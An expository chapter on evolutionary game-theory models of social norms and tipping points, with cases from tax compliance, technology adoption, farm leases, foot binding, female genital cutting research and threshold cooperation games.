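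The model can have two stable states even when they are not both norms. At a budget of 2.3 per cent, a cheater among honest taxpayers can expect fines of only 0.675 of a year's tax, so cheating is still profitable. Honesty survives because cheaters give up or get caught faster than others imitate them. The budget must exceed about 3.4 per cent before paying is a taxpayer's best choice when everyone else pays.

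### Rival technologies

People usually want a messaging app that their friends use, so choosing one is a coordination game. Firms competing for the same customers may prefer to be different. In their 2025 paper on technology adoption, Ogbo and colleagues describe two firms that each choose between a high-profit technology, H, and a conventional one, L. If both choose the same technology, each gets only half of its benefit. One of the paper's two examples has these payoffs:

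| | against H | against L |
|---|---|---|
| **H earns** | 0.5 | 2 |
| **L earns** | 1 | 0 |

Each technology is the best reply to the other, so this is an anti-coordination game. It belongs to the coexistence case of the replicator equation, and any mixed population moves to 80 per cent H. A subsidy of 0.25 for H would raise that share to 90 per cent, but the share would return to 80 per cent after the subsidy ended. The game has no tipping share, so a temporary incentive has no lasting effect. In the other example, H is better whatever the other firm does.

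"Coordination" in this paper means that two firms choose different technologies. In the 80:20 mixture, a random pair does so only 32 per cent of the time, and each firm earns 0.8 on average. Firms can do better by agreeing in advance who will use which technology. The firm that uses H compensates the other, they share the cost of the arrangement, and each ends up with 1. But a firm that chooses H and then refuses to pay compensation gets 1.5, so the agreement needs enforcement.

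An institution with a limited budget can reward firms that keep their agreements or fine those that break them. A reward and a fine of the same size give a firm that has already made an agreement the same incentive to keep it. Unlike a fine, a reward also makes agreements more attractive to firms that have stayed out of them. This probably explains why rewards did better than fines at every budget when the institution spent all its money on compliance.

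The advantage of rewards is less general than the paper's abstract suggests. If the institution spends part of its budget on persuading firms to join, fines sometimes produce more coordination. In the example where H is always better, fines lead by at most about 7.5 percentage points. In the anti-coordination example, rewards lead by up to 31 points at some settings and fines by up to 11 at others. Ogbo and colleagues simulated these results using payoffs they chose and did not test them on real firms.

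They do cite a study from Pakistan in which a subsidy for mechanised cutting helped the technology spread through a cluster of firms. The subsidy lowered the cost of adopting early and worked especially well when neighbouring firms adopted together. Those firms seem to have been playing something closer to a coordination game. Whether the tipping results apply to a technology therefore depends on whether its users gain by matching one another.

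### Customs and contracts

Young compares the theory with a range of historical and economic cases. Besides the long persistence and sudden change described earlier, the theory predicts that behaviour will be uniform within a community but differ between communities that rarely interact, even if they are otherwise similar. It also predicts "compression", meaning that people's choices vary less than their circumstances do.

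The most detailed evidence comes from farm leases in Illinois, under which a landowner and a tenant share the harvest in fixed proportions. Suppose a farm produces s and the tenant's share is x. In Young's model, the landowner's payoff is

(1 − x)s + γm

where m is the number of neighbouring farms with the same contract and γ is the value of matching each of them. The tenant must also earn at least as much as in other work nearby. If the custom is an even split, a landowner who cuts the tenant's share to 40 per cent gains 0.1s but loses γ for every neighbour who keeps to the custom. With four such neighbours, the even split survives on any farm where s is below 40γ, so farms of very different quality can have identical leases.

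If landowners follow the logit rule, the long-run probability of any pattern of leases is proportional to

exp(β(total rent + γ × number of matching neighbours))

where the second term counts pairs of neighbouring farms. The most likely pattern has one custom per region, suited to the region's average soil.

Survey data from several thousand farms fit this well. More than 98 per cent of the share contracts used one of three splits: 1/2–1/2, 2/5–3/5 or 1/3–2/3. In the north of the state the even split was customary, while in the south the landowner usually took a third or two fifths. In one northern county, nearly every lease was an even split although the best farms were almost twice as productive as the worst.

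Regional wages would hardly produce such round fractions, though they might explain why shares differ between north and south. Equal shares would be fair if better tenants got better land, but then the good farms should produce more than their soil predicts, and they don't. The evidence that custom holds these shares in place is therefore strong. The evidence that chance determined which custom each region has is weaker, because northern land tends to be more productive.

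Foot binding was a marriage norm. Families wanted brides with bound feet for their sons, so families with daughters were afraid to stop. Repeated edicts against the practice failed. According to a study by Mackie that Young summarises, reformers succeeded by founding societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. The second pledge made the first practical, because unbound daughters could marry other members' sons. A group of families could then change together while most of the country still followed the old norm, as cohesive groups can in Morris's network model.

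Duelling also survived attempts to ban it, including nine in nineteenth-century France. Legislators were in the best position to end it, but they belonged to the social circles where a man lost the most by refusing a challenge. As weapons became deadlier, French duellists went back from pistols to rapiers, with rules that limited serious injury, while the English and Americans kept their pistols. A model with only two behaviours, duelling and not duelling, would not capture this kind of adaptation.

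These histories are consistent with sudden change and local variety. But customs that faded gradually attract less attention, so famous examples like these can't show how often norms tip.

Even with good data, it is hard to distinguish a norm from people learning useful things from one another. In 70 Bangladeshi villages, women were more likely to use contraception when more women in their own religious group used it, but not when more women in the village's other religious group did. This pattern fits a norm, but women may also have heard about side effects and benefits mainly from friends of the same religion.

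A study of about 500 Kenyan women tried to distinguish the effect of social pressure from that of information by looking at how many of a woman's contacts knew one another. A close-knit circle can apply more pressure but provides less new information. In areas with little market activity, women in close-knit circles were less likely to use contraception than women in looser ones when fewer than about 71 per cent of their contacts used it, and more likely above that level. Young regards this as suggestive, since women may also have chosen contacts who were similar to them.

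### Female genital cutting: a disputed case

Mackie suggested that female genital cutting persists for the same reason foot binding did, and development agencies have spent millions of dollars on programmes that assume this. In *Female genital cutting without a cutting norm* (2015), Efferson, Vogt and colleagues set out the argument as a game between families whose children may marry. A successful marriage is worth b, and cutting costs c, which includes the girl's pain and the danger to her health. A marriage succeeds only if both families follow the same practice:

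| | against a cutting family | against a non-cutting family |
|---|---|---|
| **Cutting family earns** | b − c | −c |
| **Non-cutting family earns** | 0 | b |

If the value of a marriage, b, is greater than the cost of cutting, c, this is a coordination game. Cutting spreads when the share of families practising it is above (b + c)/2b and declines when the share is below that. If c is a quarter of b, the threshold is 62.5 per cent, so the practice would collapse if more than 37.5 per cent of families gave it up together. Many programmes therefore persuade a group of families to stop and then hold a public declaration, in the hope that the rest will follow.

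The model implies that nearly all families in a community cut their daughters or nearly none do. Efferson and colleagues tested this in 45 communities in the Sudanese state of Gezira, with data on about 2,300 girls who were starting primary school. Parents may not answer questions about cutting truthfully, so the team looked for henna on the girls' feet. Families there almost always put it on a girl's feet when she is cut, and traces stay on her toenails for weeks. Photographers photographed the girls' feet, and doctors asked the girls during a routine examination whether they had been "purified".

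One community had an estimated rate of 100 per cent. The others had lower rates, with no gap between the high ones and the low ones. A statistical model that gave each community its own rate fitted far better than one with two types of community.

A village could still contain two separate marriage markets, each with its own norm. Efferson and colleagues tried to rule this out by extending the model to let families sort themselves into separate markets. The extended model still had no stable mixture within a community. They also gave 2,260 adults a test of unconscious associations with cut and uncut girls. Two norms should have produced two clusters of scores, but there was only one. They argue that a simple coordination trap cannot explain the pattern, though they stress that marriage prospects may still matter to some families.

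Bicchieri and Marini (2015), in *Female Genital Mutilation*, reply that cutting may depend on social expectations without being a way of coordinating marriages. In some places it may be a social norm in Bicchieri's sense, and in others a custom, which people follow whatever others do. They found that changes in cutting across African countries between 1989 and 2011 were more closely related to social expectations than to economic conditions. But country-level correlations can't show whether expectations or cutting changed first, since expectations would also change if families stopped cutting for other reasons.

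Another reply, in Novak's *Persistent norms and tipping points* (2020), keeps the influence of neighbours but replaces the single tipping share with one that differs between households. Some households stop when few others have and others hold out, as in Granovetter's crowd, so a mixed community can be stable. According to a summary in the 2017 conference proceedings *Female Genital Mutilation/Cutting*, Novak tested this theory with data on 7,500 women in Burkina Faso and concluded that households can depart from an established norm. A World Bank blog post cites related work in West Africa that attributed 87 per cent of the variation in the practice's persistence to individuals and households, and little to the community.

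In the most recent test, *Social clustering of preference for female genital mutilation/cutting in south-central Ethiopia*, Myers, Gurmu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 5,163 adults in nine neighbouring areas. Only 6.3 per cent wanted cutting for a daughter or daughter-in-law, ranging from 1.4 to 12.1 per cent across areas. People were more likely to want it if those they chatted with, respected or could borrow money from wanted it too. There was no clear sign of this among people who gave one another advice about marriage, where the coordination theory gives most reason to expect it.

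Myers and colleagues see negligible evidence of a coordination norm, but a population that had already tipped away from cutting would also show almost no support for it, apart from a few holdouts. Earlier data suggest a more gradual decline. In 2010, mothers in the same population reported that 87 per cent of their married daughters aged 35 or over had been cut, compared with 53 per cent of those under 25. Some respondents may also have concealed their support because the practice is illegal.

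A norm may also change in stages. Gulesci, Jindani and colleagues (2025), in *A Stepping Stone Approach to Norm Transitions*, model a less harmful practice that lies between the old norm and abandoning it. This practice can make the first step easier, but it can also become a new norm that is hard to leave. The outcome depends on the size of the social penalties relative to people's private gains from each practice. Gulesci and colleagues report that in Somalia the "Sunna" form of female genital cutting has almost completely displaced the "Pharaonic" form.

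The dispute matters for public declarations. If families differ widely in their reasons, a declaration may attract only those who were already willing to stop. Vogt warns in a University of Zurich article that it could have little or no effect on the others. Novak's theory allows for declarations to have more influence, but a programme would need to know which families are close to changing their minds.

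### Tasks that need a minimum number of people

In some games the threshold is part of the task. *Generalized Social Dilemmas* describes a stag hunt, originally by Pacheco and colleagues, in which at least L members of a group of n must take part for the hunt to succeed. If k people hunt and k is at least L, everyone in the group receives kV/n, including those who did not hunt. Each hunter loses K whether or not the hunt succeeds.

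Suppose groups of five form at random from a large population, three hunters are enough, and hunting costs 1. A person who joins two others makes the hunt succeed and gains 3V/5. One who joins three or four others adds only V/5 to their own payoff, and one who joins fewer than two gains nothing. Averaging over all possible groups gives:

| V | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3 | hunting dies out from any starting share |
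| 4 | hunting dies out if it starts below 41%, and otherwise settles at 82% |
| 6 | hunting dies out if it starts below 29%, and otherwise everyone hunts |

At V = 4 there is a tipping share but no norm of hunting, because when nearly everyone hunts, the hunt will succeed anyway and staying at home has a higher payoff. *Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* shows that a game with d players and two behaviours can have up to d − 1 mixtures at which both behaviours have the same payoff, so a two-person game cannot have both a tipping share and a stable mixture.

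The long-run comparison between norms also extends to groups. In a large population, a lone hunter is more likely to convert everyone than a lone non-hunter is if hunting has the higher total payoff across the cases of zero to four hunting partners. In this game the condition is V > nK, or V > 5 in the example. The number of hunters required, L, cancels out, so it doesn't affect which takeover is more likely, though it does affect how many people must start together.

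These results can reverse in a very small population. According to *Dying to cooperate*, selection can change direction when the population is no larger than the group. If all five people belong to the same group, everyone receives the same share of the meat, but only the hunters bear the burden of hunting. People who stay at home always do better than the hunters, so imitation eliminates hunting however large V is. Someone who worked out the best reply would still join two other hunters, because without a third there would be no meat. Whether hunting survives in such a small population can depend on whether people copy success or consider what their own contribution achieves.

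*Ancestral social environments plus nonlinear benefits can explain cooperation in human societies* (2022) describes how contributors in threshold games can persist once they are common but cannot invade when they are rare. The same is true if the benefit rises along a smooth S-shaped curve instead of jumping at a fixed number of contributors.

People may also have to agree on how much each should give. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* (2012), six players contribute to a common fund over ten rounds. If they miss a target, they may lose whatever they have kept. Many ways of reaching the target exactly are equilibria, including unequal ones, so a group can agree that the target is worth reaching and still fail because each member waits for others to contribute.

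### When the theory applies to a new case

The tipping results require each behaviour to be the best reply to itself. Yanagizawa-Drott (2026) surveys norm change in developing countries using a framework that divides the value of an action into intrinsic worth, material payoff and social effects. Two norms can exist only if the social effects are large enough to reverse a person's choice. If families value a practice for its own sake, they will not change their minds when a critical mass of others abandons it.

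People must also be similar enough in how many others they need to see adopt a behavior before they adopt it themselves. If these thresholds vary widely, the population can settle at a mixture of behaviors and shift gradually when incentives change.

The analyst needs to know whose behaviour influences each decision. A farmer may respond to neighbours, a family to the people its children could marry, and a firm to its competitors, though the firm may do the opposite of what they do. A tipping share calculated for a whole country is of little use if people respond only to their own village.

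The model applies only if payoffs stay fixed while behaviour changes, or change in a way the model includes. Payoffs do not stay fixed when enforcement budgets depend on tax revenue, or when a government withdraws a subsidy as soon as a technology becomes popular.

Predictions about which norm prevails in the long run also require that the group last much longer than the usual time between changes of norm, and that someone occasionally try the alternative. Farm leases that families renew for generations might last long enough, but a project team that breaks up after a year would not.

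Finally, researchers need data that let them distinguish a norm from a shared cause, such as the same soil, law or information. Where a practice is already nearly universal or nearly extinct, a single survey isn't enough, and they would need to follow the same communities over time.
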